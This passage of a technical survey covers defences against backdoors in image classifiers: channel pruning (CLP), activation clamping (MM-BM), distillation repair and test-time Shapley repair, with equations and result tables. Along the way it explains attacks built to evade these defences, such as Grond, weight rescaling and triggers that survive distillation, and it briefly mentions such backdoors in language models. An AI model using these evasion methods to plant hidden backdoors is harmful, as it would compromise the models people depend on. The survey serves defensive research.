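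Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the same trick can protect a classifier in three cases where the true labels have enough structure to link a chosen input to random ones. When the labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, such as a shallow decision tree or a rule that depends on only a few inputs, they can produce an entire clean model. When the labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial, they can efficiently compute a safe answer for one input at a time. Their methods only query the suspect model and assume nothing about it that the user cannot verify. Averaging over noisy copies of an input does not give this protection, because an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input without noticeably lowering overall accuracy.

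The proofs guarantee that the result is essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, and that it is accurate on average, but not that it is correct on any particular input. They also assume conditions far from image classification, where nobody expects "cat" to be close to a low-degree polynomial in the pixels. The paper describes its findings as preliminary evidence for real-world use.

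Some of the method's constructions still need correctly labelled samples. Christiano, Hilton and others studied a version of the problem in which the defender has only samples labelled by the suspect model, much like the user of a downloaded classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues report that defence in this setting is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

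## Repair by pruning or limiting outlier channels

Practical repairs for image classifiers often rely on a backdoor making a few channels behave unusually. A channel is the grid of activations that one filter in a convolutional layer produces. Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP), from 2022, deletes channels whose weights make them unusually sensitive, and needs no data. MM-BM, the repair method published with MM-BD, uses a few labelled clean images to limit how large each channel's activations can get. Both worked on most of the attacks their developers tried, but a backdoor that creates no outlier channels can survive them.

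### How sensitive one channel can be

Because a small trigger can change a network's answer completely, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reasoned that some channels must be unusually sensitive to small changes. They measured this with the Lipschitz constant, which for a function $g$ is the smallest number $L$ such that

$$\|g(x) - g(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

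If a channel has a constant of 5, moving the image by a distance of 1 moves the channel's output by at most 5.

Computing this constant exactly is impractical for a deep network, but an upper bound is easy to find. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a constant, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. The multiplication can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most the spectral norm of the matrix, $\sigma(W) = \max_{z \neq 0} \|Wz\|_2 / \|z\|_2$. Adding a constant does not affect the difference, and ReLU never enlarges it. The bounds for successive layers therefore multiply. For channel $k$ of layer $l$, with its own weights $w_k^{(l)}$,

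$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}} \;\le\; \sigma\big(w_k^{(l)}\big) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big).$$

Suppose the first two layers can stretch a difference by factors of up to 2 and 3. A channel in the third layer with a norm of 1.5 then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9, and a channel with a norm of 6 has one of at most 36. The factor of 2 × 3 is the same for every channel in the layer, so ranking the channels by norm also ranks them by upper bound. Their true Lipschitz constants may rank differently, because the changes that one layer stretches most may not be those that the next layer stretches most.

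### Choosing which channels to prune

Most image classifiers follow each convolution with batch normalisation, which rescales every channel using an average and a variance recorded during training. CLP merges the two operations before computing any norms. If $v_k$ is the recorded variance, $\gamma_k$ a learned scale and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the merged weights are

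$$\hat{w}_k = \frac{\gamma_k}{\sqrt{v_k + \epsilon}}\; w_k.$$

All these numbers are stored in the model. The merging matters because a filter with small weights can still be very sensitive. For example, a filter with a norm of 0.5, a recorded variance of 0.01 and a learned scale of 0.6 has a merged norm of about 3.

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Merge each filter with its batch normalisation.
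2. Arrange the filter's weights as a matrix, with a row for each input channel and a column for each position in the filter, and compute its spectral norm. This approximates the norm of the full convolution, which would require a far larger matrix.
3. For each layer, compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of these norms.
4. Set the weights of every channel whose norm exceeds $\mu + u s$ to zero.

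The threshold $u$ is the only setting. Zheng and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for TinyImageNet.

For example, a layer of 20 channels might have nine with a norm of 0.9, nine with 1.1, one with 1.0 and one with 3.0. The mean is 1.1 and the standard deviation 0.446, so with $u = 3$ the threshold is 2.44, and CLP prunes only the channel at 3.0. In a layer half the size, with four channels at 0.9, four at 1.1, one at 1.0 and the same outlier at 3.0, the mean rises to 1.2 and the standard deviation to 0.607. The threshold is then 3.02, so CLP prunes nothing.

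Raising the outlier's norm to 300 would not help, because an outlier also inflates the standard deviation. Suppose one of $K$ channels lies a distance $d$ above the mean. The other $K-1$ must then lie a total of $d$ below it, and their squared deviations are smallest when each lies $d/(K-1)$ below. Therefore

$$K s^2 \;\ge\; d^2 + (K-1)\Big(\frac{d}{K-1}\Big)^2 = \frac{K}{K-1}\, d^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \le s\sqrt{K-1}.$$

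With ten channels, $d$ is at most $3s$. The algorithm in the conference version of the paper, *Channel Lipschitzness Based Backdoor Removal*, divides by $K$ when computing the standard deviation and prunes only channels whose norms are strictly above the threshold. It therefore never prunes a channel from a layer with ten or fewer channels at $u = 3$, or from one with 26 or fewer at $u = 5$.

This did not affect the main experiments, because the convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 have at least 64 channels. But by the same argument, CLP at $u = 3$ always prunes fewer than a tenth of the channels in any layer. If seven channels out of 64 share a backdoor and have equally large norms, CLP prunes none of them.

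### Evidence that sensitive channels carry the backdoor

To check whether the norms identify the right channels, Zheng and colleagues defined the trigger-activated change (TAC). This is the average change in a channel's output when the trigger is added to an image:

$$\text{TAC}_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big\| F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x)) \big\|_2,$$

where $D$ is a set of test images and $\delta$ adds the trigger. Only someone who has the trigger can compute it, so it is a research tool and not a defence. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, TAC and the Lipschitz bound were strongly correlated, and most channels with an extreme TAC also had an abnormally large bound.

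The earlier evidence came from only one model, but a later experiment also supports the idea that a few channels carry the backdoor. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, pruned channels in order of TAC for ten attacks. For each attack, they found a threshold that removed the backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a software collection for comparing attacks and defences, now offers both measures as analysis tools.

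The table below gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, that Zheng and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. Every method except CLP had 500 labelled clean images.

| Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | Neural Attention Distillation | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 100.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 93.9 | 60.8 | 66.8 | 1.3 | 86.2 | 1.1 |
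| Trojan (trigger tuned to excite chosen neurons) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.4 | 5.8 | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Clean-label (poisoned images keep correct labels) | 100.0 | 0.4 | 93.2 | 0.4 | 11.8 | 2.8 |
| Blended pattern | 99.6 | 70.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Input-aware (trigger differs by image) | 97.9 | 9.5 | 21.3 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| WaNet (warps the image) | 99.7 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average loss of clean accuracy, in points | – | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

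For three of the attacks, the published clean accuracy and ASR figures for Neural Attention Distillation and Adversarial Neuron Pruning are identical to two decimals. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison between those two methods is doubtful. It does not affect CLP's own results, which are strong for a method that used no images. CLP also handled the all-to-all attack easily, because it doesn't need to identify a target class. On TinyImageNet, it lowered the average ASR to 1.9% and lost one point of accuracy, while Adversarial Neuron Pruning with 1,000 labelled images lowered it to 17.6% and lost 2.5 points. CLP took under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

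Tuning $u$ depends more on data than the rest of the method does. Setting it too low removes useful channels, and setting it too high can leave the backdoor in place, but a defender with no images cannot measure clean accuracy or ASR and so has to rely on a default value. Values between 3 and 4 worked reasonably well on all six networks tested, although the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. The clean-label attack left the narrowest range of good values, and it kept an ASR of about 10% after pruning when only 1% of the training images were poisoned.

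### Backdoors without outlier channels

Xu and colleagues tested CLP on 12 existing attacks, again with ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. It reduced the ASR below 10% for nine of them. It had almost no effect on Narcissus, whose trigger consists of features typical of the target class, or on Adap-blend, which poisons some images without changing their labels. Their ASRs after CLP were 97.8% and 99.6%. The ordinary BadNets attack still had an ASR of 49.0%, compared with 1.4% in the original experiments. The two groups used different learning rates and poisoning rates, so CLP's effectiveness may depend heavily on how the attacker trained the model.

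Their own attack, Grond, deliberately removes the outliers. It has two parts:

1. The attacker trains a separate clean model and uses it to find one faint pattern that pushes any image towards the target class. They add this pattern to some training images of that class and leave the labels correct.
2. After each pass through the training data, the attacker computes the channel norms much as CLP does. Any channel more than three standard deviations above its layer's mean has its weights replaced by the layer's average weights. (Setting them to zero stopped the training from converging.)

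The network thus has to learn a backdoor that survives repeated pruning, and it spreads the backdoor over many ordinary channels. CLP reduced Grond's ASR only from 98.0% to 87.9%. Even pruning by TAC, which uses full knowledge of the trigger, could not remove the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy. When Xu and colleagues left out the second part, CLP stopped the attack on ResNet-18, so the attack's resistance to CLP depended on limiting the norms.

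That step made no difference on InceptionNeXt, a more recent network, where CLP left the ASR at 96.6% even without it. The network design may therefore explain CLP's poor results on 200 classes of ImageNet, for which Xu and colleagues used a larger InceptionNeXt. Six of eight older attacks kept an ASR above 60% there, compared with only two of eight on German traffic signs with ResNet-18. CLP's measure also does not apply directly to attention layers, the main component of transformers, because they have no convolutional channels.

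An attack can survive CLP even when the attacker did not use CLP during training. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) presents an attack on networks that learn from unlabelled images by comparing altered copies of them. The attack's ASR stayed high under CLP for every $u$ from 5.5 down to 2.

An attacker who can edit the weights may be able to evade CLP without retraining. In a plain ReLU network, dividing a channel's weights and bias by ten and multiplying the weights that read its output by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged but cuts the channel's norm to a tenth. This raises the next layer's norms, but the attacker can rescale those channels too, moving the excess towards the final layer, which CLP does not prune. Shortcut connections, which carry activations past some layers, make this harder in a ResNet but do not rule it out.

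### Limiting activations with MM-BM

The channels a backdoor uses may stand out by how strongly they respond to the trigger, as well as by their weights. For example, if a channel never exceeds 4 on clean images but reaches 25 when the trigger is present, it can be clamped by replacing any value above 5 with 5. This would not change the network's output on clean images and would remove most of the trigger's influence.

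MM-BM finds such limits by optimisation. Let $g_c(x)$ be the original logit of class $c$ for image $x$, and $\bar{g}_c(x; Z)$ the logit after clamping activations at the limits $Z$. For a small set $D$ of clean images and the set of classes $Y$, the method minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D|\,|Y|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{c \in Y} \big[\bar{g}_c(x; Z) - g_c(x)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_l \|z_l\|_2,$$

where $z_l$ contains the limits for layer $l$. The first term keeps the answers on clean images close to the original ones, and the second pushes the limits down. The procedure is as follows:

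1. Start with limits so high that they have no effect, and a small $\lambda$.
2. Adjust the limits by one step of gradient descent.
3. Measure accuracy on $D$. If it is at least 95%, increase $\lambda$ to tighten the limits further; otherwise reduce it.
4. Repeat, and keep the tightest limits that met the accuracy requirement.

Only the third step uses labels. Because the images are clean, a defender could probably use the suspect model's own predictions instead and check how often the clamped model's predictions match them. In the experiments, MM-BM limited only three layers of each network, with one limit per filter.

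*MM-BD* compares MM-BM with three earlier repair methods on CIFAR-10. The averages below separate the chessboard trigger, a faint pattern over the whole image, from the four triggers that change only a pixel or a small patch.

| Repair | Clean images per class | ASR, pixel and patch triggers | ASR, chessboard | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96% | 100% | 91% |
| Neural Cleanse, unlearning | 500 | 44% | 39% | 86% |
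| Fine-Pruning | 500 | 78% | 42% | 91% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 250 | 4% | 3% | 85% |
| MM-BM | 20 | 7% | 99% | 89% |
| MM-BM | 500 | 2% | 54% | 90% |

With 20 images per class, MM-BM came close to Neural Attention Distillation on the pixel and patch triggers and preserved more accuracy. The benefit of extra images may be smaller than the last row shows, since the paper's text suggests that row also includes Fine-Pruning.

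The chessboard trigger brightens every other pixel by only 3/255 of the full range. To find out why clamping failed on it, the MM-BM developers fitted a second set of limits to triggered images, which showed how high activations had to go for the backdoor to work. For a patch trigger, some of these limits were far above those fitted to clean images, but for the chessboard, the two sets were nearly the same. The network seems to detect the chessboard through many moderate activation changes, which a limit on each channel cannot block without also affecting clean images.

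MM-BM does not require knowledge of the target class, and it reduced the ASR of ten all-to-all attacks to 1.7% on average. It reduced the average ASR to 2.3% on models that an attacker had trained to lower the target class's maximum margin, including some that evaded MM-BD. Results on other datasets were mixed. A one-pixel backdoor still had an ASR of 26.8% on traffic signs after repair, and a single-colour patch had one of 16.9% on CIFAR-100.

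### What each repair changes in the model

CLP removes a channel for every input, so it also removes whatever the channel contributed to recognising clean images. MM-BM limits activations without changing any weights, so the model gives the same answer as before if none of an image's activations reaches a limit. MM-BM is therefore probably safer to apply to a model that has no backdoor, but it leaves a backdoor's weights in place, and anyone who removes the limits restores the backdoor. Since MM-BM fits each limit to a filter's own range on clean images, an attacker who rescales channels should have less success against it than against CLP.

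Another option is to clip the weights themselves. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) includes clipping among its test defences, with limits from 10% to 100% of the model's largest weight. It reports the strictest limit that keeps clean accuracy within 5% of its original value. Choosing that limit again requires labelled images. Other data-free repairs change the network more extensively. *DHBE* (2023) uses distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, and *Clean and Compact* (2025) combines repair with compression.

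Xu and colleagues tested Grond against 17 defences, but not MM-BM. Grond's trigger changes each CIFAR-10 pixel by at most 8/255 and, like the chessboard trigger, slightly excites many channels, so clamping would probably work poorly against it too.

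## Repair with unlabelled data, clean or partly poisoned

A defender who has unlabelled images can train a second network to copy the suspect network's outputs on them. If none of the images contains the trigger, the training data includes ordinary behaviour but no examples of the backdoor. On standard attacks, this works about as well as the best repairs that use labels. It can fail if the images come from an unsuitable source, if some of them contain the trigger, or if the attacker built the backdoor to survive copying. Another method uses triggered images to find the backdoor, and needs a batch of only 100 inputs.

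### Training a partly reset copy

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, usually to make a small model from a large one. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues used it to repair a suspect network, with that network as the teacher and a partly reset copy of it as the student. Neural Attention Distillation also has a teacher and a student, but it needs labels to make the teacher.

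The student has to match the teacher's probabilities for all classes, not just its top answer. If $z_k$ is a network's logit for class $k$, its probability for that class is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how much the less likely classes count. For example, logits of 6 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "ship" give probabilities of 98%, 1.8% and 0.2% at $T = 1$, but 63%, 23% and 14% at $T = 4$. At the higher temperature, the student also learns that this cat looks more like a dog than a ship. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities $p^t$ and the student's $p^s$, averaged over the unlabelled images $D$:

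$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \sum_k p^t_k(x) \log \frac{p^t_k(x)}{p^s_k(x)}$$

It is zero when the two networks agree exactly, and the correct class appears nowhere in it.

The repair of a ResNet-18 goes as follows:

1. Copy the suspect network. In each layer, pick a share of the individual weights at random and replace them with new random values.
2. Use a share of 1% in the first layer and the first two blocks, 3% in the next two blocks, then 9% in two more and 27% in the last two. Use 10% in the final layer, which produces the logits.
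3. Run the unlabelled images, randomly cropped and mirrored, through both networks, and adjust the student to reduce the loss.
4. After 100 passes through the images, discard the teacher and keep the student.

The reset is essential because an exact copy would agree with the teacher on every image, so the loss would be zero and training would change nothing. Resetting some weights damages both the ordinary behaviour and the backdoor, and training on clean images then restores only the ordinary behaviour.

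To decide which layers to reset, Pang and colleagues reset one group of layers at a time and plotted how the network then arranged clean and triggered images. Clean images of the same class no longer formed a group when the early layers were reset, but they still did when the later layers were reset, which also partly broke the link between the trigger and the target class. Early layers detect simple features that every class relies on, which probably makes damage there harder to repair.

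Their comparison after training supports only part of this reasoning. With about 20% of all weights reset in each case, clean accuracy was 86.3% when the early layers were reset most and 91.6% when the later layers were reset most. Resetting the same share in every layer worked almost as well as the latter, with a clean accuracy of 91.4% and an average attack success rate (ASR) of 3.9%, compared with 3.7%. A defender therefore needs to avoid heavy resets in the early layers, but the exact shares seem to matter little.

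### Comparison with labelled repairs

The main experiments covered six attacks, with 14 backdoored models for each attack and dataset. Every repair method had 2,500 clean images that the models had not seen in training, and all but the distillation method also had the labels. Among the labelled methods, Mode Connectivity Repair looks for a clean network on a path between two existing ones, and I-BAU alternates between finding a perturbation that makes the network misclassify images and training the network to resist it. The table shows averages over the six attacks, in percent.

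| Repair | CIFAR-10, ASR | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | Traffic signs, ASR | Traffic signs, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2 | 92.7 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 21.3 | 92.0 | 54.9 | 99.8 |
| Fine-Pruning | 22.6 | 92.3 | 51.8 | 99.7 |
| Mode Connectivity Repair | 3.0 | 87.7 | 27.2 | 99.7 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.6 | 90.1 | 16.3 | 95.8 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 11.3 | 91.8 | 31.8 | 99.8 |
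| I-BAU | 10.5 | 91.2 | 5.3 | 99.8 |
| Distillation, 2,500 unlabelled images | 3.7 | 91.6 | 0.5 | 97.1 |
| Distillation, 5,000 unlabelled images | 4.9 | 92.1 | 1.3 | 98.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the two labelled methods with a lower ASR also lost more accuracy. The methods differed most on the label-consistent attack, which poisons images of the target class without changing their labels. Distillation lowered its ASR from 99.55% to 1.81%, while fine-tuning left it at 97.14% and Neural Attention Distillation at 52.74%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the attack's altered images make it hard for fine-tuning to reconnect normal images with the target class. However, fine-tuning almost completely removed a clean-label attack in Zheng and colleagues' tests, so the gap may be partly due to the fine-tuning settings.

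The traffic-sign averages depend heavily on one attack, which adds a striped pattern to the image. At its usual strength, the pattern did not produce a working backdoor on traffic signs, so it was made three times as strong. Five of the six labelled repairs then left the attack's ASR at 78% or more. The sixth, I-BAU, left it at 31%, and distillation lowered it to 1.6%. Without this attack, the averages would be 0.2% for I-BAU, 0.3% for distillation and 3.9% for Adversarial Neuron Pruning.

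Distillation was weaker against WaNet, which warps the image. On CIFAR-10 it left an ASR of 9.9% with 2,500 images and 16.7% with 5,000, while four of the labelled methods got below 1.2%. Distillation was also weaker when a large part of the training set was poisoned. With 20% of the images poisoned, BadNets had an ASR of 19.3% after distillation but only 1.6% after Neural Attention Distillation. The proposed explanation is that heavy poisoning biases the teacher towards the target class even on clean images, and the student copies the bias. All-to-all attacks spread that bias over every class, and their ASR after distillation was lower, at 9.9% for the same poisoning rate.

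The main drawback is the number of images needed. The experiments drew on a defence set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the main results used 2,500, equal to 5% of the training set. For a large face recogniser, 5% would be a great many photographs, though they wouldn't need labels. Some newer methods need far fewer images. Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples through Unlearning and Relearning*, also reset weights, but only in neurons that look suspicious, which they find by training the network to do badly on a few labelled clean images and noting which neurons in the final layer change most. Yang (2026), in *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, reports that less than 0.1% of the clean data can be enough, which for CIFAR-10 would be fewer than 50 images.

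Independent tests of the distillation repair are scarce. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) ran more than 122,000 experiments on 16 repair methods for *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, but left this one out. They said it assumes access to images from outside the training distribution, so a fair test would need several extra datasets. But it also works with ordinary unlabelled images, so they could have included it on the same terms as the others.

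### Why self-labelling alone is not enough

Fine-tuning the suspect model on its own answers to clean images would barely change its weights. Most of those answers are correct, but the model already gives them, usually with high confidence. Ordinary fine-tuning provides a slightly stronger training signal, because the true labels also correct the model's mistakes, but it still left the label-consistent attack almost intact.

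Self-labelling works much better after a partial reset. When Pang and colleagues reset the student as usual but trained it only on the teacher's top answers, the average ASR was 2.8% and clean accuracy was 90.5%. Training it to match the teacher's full probabilities gave 3.7% and 91.6%. The reset therefore appears to be mainly responsible for removing the backdoor, while matching the full probabilities preserves some accuracy.

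The teacher's probabilities matter more when the images fit none of the model's classes. A photograph of a teapot has no correct label in CIFAR-10, so training the student to label it a ship would teach it something false. The probabilities at least show which classes the teapot resembles and how strongly. With TinyImageNet images, clean accuracy was 91.1% when the student matched the probabilities and 88.8% when it copied only the top answers.

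A full reset also removes backdoors but loses more accuracy. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, trained smaller students from scratch on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. None of the ten attacks tested kept an ASR above 18%, but the students' clean accuracy was 69% to 79%, compared with 90% to 94% for their teachers. Some of that gap is due to the students' smaller size, but it still suggests how much a student gains from starting with most of the teacher's weights.

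### Unrelated and synthetic images

Since the loss doesn't need the correct class, the images don't have to show anything the model was trained to recognise. Pang and colleagues repaired their CIFAR-10 models with three sets of outside images: 2,500 traffic signs, 2,500 photographs from TinyImageNet, and 20,000 photographs from 1,000 classes. The table gives results in percent for the three most troublesome attacks.

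| Unlabelled images | ASR, blended noise | ASR, striped pattern | ASR, WaNet | ASR, average of six attacks | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 3.7 | 91.6 |
| Traffic signs | 6.7 | 1.0 | 83.9 | 18.0 | 82.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 61.8 | 14.6 | 7.6 | 15.3 | 91.1 |
| 1,000 classes | 11.9 | 17.8 | 22.6 | 9.7 | 92.0 |

The photographs preserved accuracy almost as well as CIFAR-10 images did, perhaps because many show similar things. Using traffic signs lowered accuracy by about ten points. The attacks that survived best have triggers that change the whole image slightly, and adding more photographs from the two larger collections made these attacks more successful. This may be because photographs from the internet sometimes contain faint noise or distortion that resembles such a trigger. The teacher then responds partly as if the trigger were present, and the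 student learns from that response. With the number of images fixed at 2,000, however, the ASR tended to fall when the images came from more classes.

Narrow or artificial image sets can transfer the backdoor almost completely. Hong and colleagues tested three ways of distilling a model without its training data. Each passed on three to eight of the ten backdoors with an ASR above 90%. Two of the methods generate images on which the teacher and student disagree as much as possible. This makes distillation efficient, but a student without the backdoor disagrees strongly with its teacher about anything resembling the trigger, so these methods can readily generate such images.

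The third method uses patches cut from a single large photograph. The photograph had no added trigger and the teacher played no part in choosing the patches, but a watermark backdoor still reached an ASR of 100% in the student. Hong and colleagues note that the watermark looks like random noise, so the random alterations applied to the patches could resemble it. This experiment differs from a partial reset in several ways, including that the student started from scratch, but it shows that images without triggers can still be unsafe.

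Their remedy, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free Distillation, has two parts:

1. Shuffle the channels in the teacher's last few layers. This changes the teacher's answer to most ordinary images but often not to triggered ones, because a backdoor tends to depend on few channels. Avoid generating images whose answer survives the shuffling, or give them less weight.
2. Towards the end of training, find one perturbation that changes the student's outputs on most images, and train the student to ignore it.

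For a student distilled from generated images, this lowered the ASR of a BadNets attack from 96.9% to 0.7%, and accuracy fell from 71.9% to 68.3%. With patches from the single photograph, the watermark backdoor still had an ASR of 21.8%, and accuracy fell from 82.3% to 62.3%. *NBA* (2024) uses an idea similar to the second part when the defender has clean images. It alters some of them until they act like triggered inputs, so the student can unlearn its response to them.

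### How the source affects labelled repairs

The source of the images also matters to methods that use labels, though differently. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared images used to train the model with four kinds that were not: images held back from the training set, images with altered brightness, synthetic images, and ImageNet photographs chosen to fit the CIFAR-10 classes. Each set was 5% the size of the training set. The results below, in percent, are for fine-tuning a model with a BadNets backdoor.

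| Images used for fine-tuning | ASR | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the training set | 1.9 | 88.7 | 89.1 |
| Altered brightness | 1.6 | 88.2 | 88.6 |
| Synthetic | 3.2 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.7 | 76.4 | 85.1 |

The source of the images barely changed the ASR but changed accuracy by 12 points. In the distillation experiments with photographs, accuracy was stable but the backdoor was removed less reliably. This difference is plausible because fine-tuning on outside images teaches the network a new version of the task, whereas distillation trains towards the old network's outputs. However, the two groups used different networks and photographs, so the comparison is loose. Pruning methods, which change fewer weights, lost less accuracy than fine-tuning.

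Images from the original training set preserved the most accuracy but sometimes left the backdoor in place, for example when Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a blended-pattern backdoor. Images the model was not trained on probably help remove the backdoor because they push the weights further from their backdoored values.

The last column of the table shows the effect of their remedy, Guided Input Calibration. Before the repair, it changes each image $x_i$ slightly, so that the suspect model becomes more confident of the correct class $y_i$:

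$$\min_{\epsilon_i} \ \ell\big(f(x_i + \epsilon_i),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{with no pixel changing by more than } 0.1$$

Calibration makes outside images look more like training images to the model. On TinyImageNet, a strong form of fine-tuning on synthetic images had reduced accuracy to 15.4%, and calibration raised it to 39.6%. Calibration also occasionally raised the attack success rate slightly.

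Calibration needs a correct class for every image. A defender without labels could use the model's own predictions, but that would be riskier. If the model wrongly assigned an image to the attacker's target class, calibration would strengthen whatever features pointed to that class, possibly including something like the trigger. Wei and colleagues found no sign of triggers in their calibrated images, but they had correct labels.

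### Backdoors built to survive distillation

Distillation removes an ordinary backdoor because clean images almost never contain the trigger. An attacker can prevent this removal by choosing a trigger that clean images do contain. *INK* (2023) presents an early attack of this kind, based on natural image features. When a student learned from a backdoored teacher, four standard backdoors mostly disappeared, but the natural-feature backdoor worked about as well in the student as in the teacher, and sometimes better.

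Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, automated the choice of trigger. Their attack finds a simple visual pattern that a few percent of the training images already share, and changes only the labels of those images. The teacher learns to associate the pattern with the target class. Some of the clean images used for distillation also contain the pattern, so the student learns the same association. The attacker can later add the pattern to any image. On ImageNet, a BadNets backdoor had an ASR of 99% in the teacher and about 0.1% in the student, while the new backdoors kept an ASR of 95% to 99% in the student.

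Changing the source of the images did not reliably stop the backdoor from passing to the student. Students acquired it from a different collection of photographs, and even from computer-generated pictures. It disappeared when the distillation set contained no images of the target class, but a defender usually doesn't know which class that is. Lee and colleagues trained their students from scratch. A partly reset copy starts with most of the teacher's weights, so it would probably keep such a backdoor at least as easily.

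The attacker has to control the training labels, and the attack lowered the teachers' clean accuracy by between 1.6 and 3.6 points. *BackWeak* (2025) instead fine-tunes the teacher to respond to a faint trigger that would have almost no effect on a clean model. The aim is again a backdoor that passes to any student, even if the user distils on private data. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models, where existing backdoors did not reliably pass to the student through distillation but one designed to do so did.

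### Triggered images in the unlabelled set

So far we have assumed that the defender's images contain no deliberately added triggers. If some do, the teacher assigns those images to the target class, and the student learns to do the same. This amounts to the original poisoning attack, with the suspect model supplying the false labels.

It might not take many such images. In tests by Pang and colleagues, poisoning 1% of the training set gave a BadNets backdoor an ASR of 98.2%, and 1% of 2,500 unlabelled images is 25. This is only a rough guide, because their repair experiments used only clean images, and a student that already has most of its weights may not learn the way a new network does.

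Unlabelled images from an attacker are dangerous even if the teacher is clean. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, altered images so that a clean teacher assigned them to the attacker's chosen class, then added a trigger. A student trained on these images learned to associate the trigger with that class. Repair with unchecked images could therefore plant a backdoor in a model that had none.

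### Repair from one batch of test inputs

To exploit a backdoor in a deployed model, an attacker has to send it triggered inputs, which contain information that clean images lack. *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (Guan, Liang and He, 2023) uses these inputs to repair a model from one batch of 100 unlabelled inputs, of which typically ten are triggered.

The method first separates the triggered inputs from the clean ones. For each input, it temporarily deletes neurons that the input activates strongly but that matter little to the model's other answers, then counts how many predictions change across the whole batch. If the input contains the trigger, the deleted neurons are likely to include those of the backdoor, so the predictions for the other triggered inputs change as well. Deleting the neurons selected for a triggered input might change 13 predictions, nine for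 triggered inputs and four for clean ones, whereas deleting those selected for a clean input might change only five. The method treats the six inputs with the highest counts as triggered.

Next it has to find the neurons that carry the backdoor. High activation is a poor guide, because neurons for ordinary features can be highly active too. Deleting neurons one at a time can also mislead. If either of two neurons can trigger the backdoor alone, deleting just one leaves the backdoor working, so both seem harmless.

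Guan and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. The method deletes neurons in a random order and records how much performance drops as each one goes. A neuron's score is its average drop over many orders:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[ V\big(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}\big) - V\big(S_\pi^i\big) \Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is a random order, $S_\pi^i$ is the set of neurons that remain after neuron $i$ is deleted, and $V$ measures performance. In the example with two neurons, the backdoor stops working when the second one is deleted. Each is second in half of all orders, so each gets half the credit. An exact calculation would take far too long for a real network, but an estimate from 40 random orders proved accurate enough. The method also stops going through an order once performance has collapsed, since later deletions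 make almost no difference.

The method computes two scores for each neuron. The first measures the neuron's importance to the backdoor, by how often the six suspected inputs still get their original answers. The second measures its importance to the model's answers on the whole batch, using absolute values so that helpful and harmful effects do not cancel out. Both scores treat the model's original predictions as the correct labels. The repair permanently deletes neurons that rank high on the first score and low on the second. Requiring a low second score protects the model when some of the six inputs are clean.

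On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the repair lowered the average ASR over seven attacks from 88.2% to 2.3%, and clean accuracy from 92.3% to 89.7%. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which used 5% of the training data with its labels, left an ASR of 12.7% and an accuracy of 87.8%. On TinyImageNet, the repair lowered the average ASR from 99.0% to 2.1% but also lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. The repair has no clean data for fine-tuning, so it cannot recover the lost accuracy. The table shows how the CIFAR-10 results varied with the batch for a VGG-19.

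| Inputs in the batch | Share with the trigger | ASR after repair | Clean accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 85.4% | 89.9% |
| 100 | 5% | 2.8% | 87.0% |
| 100 | 10% | 2.6% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 20% | 1.7% | 87.7% |
| 50 | 10% | 2.6% | 86.9% |
| 200 | 10% | 2.1% | 87.9% |

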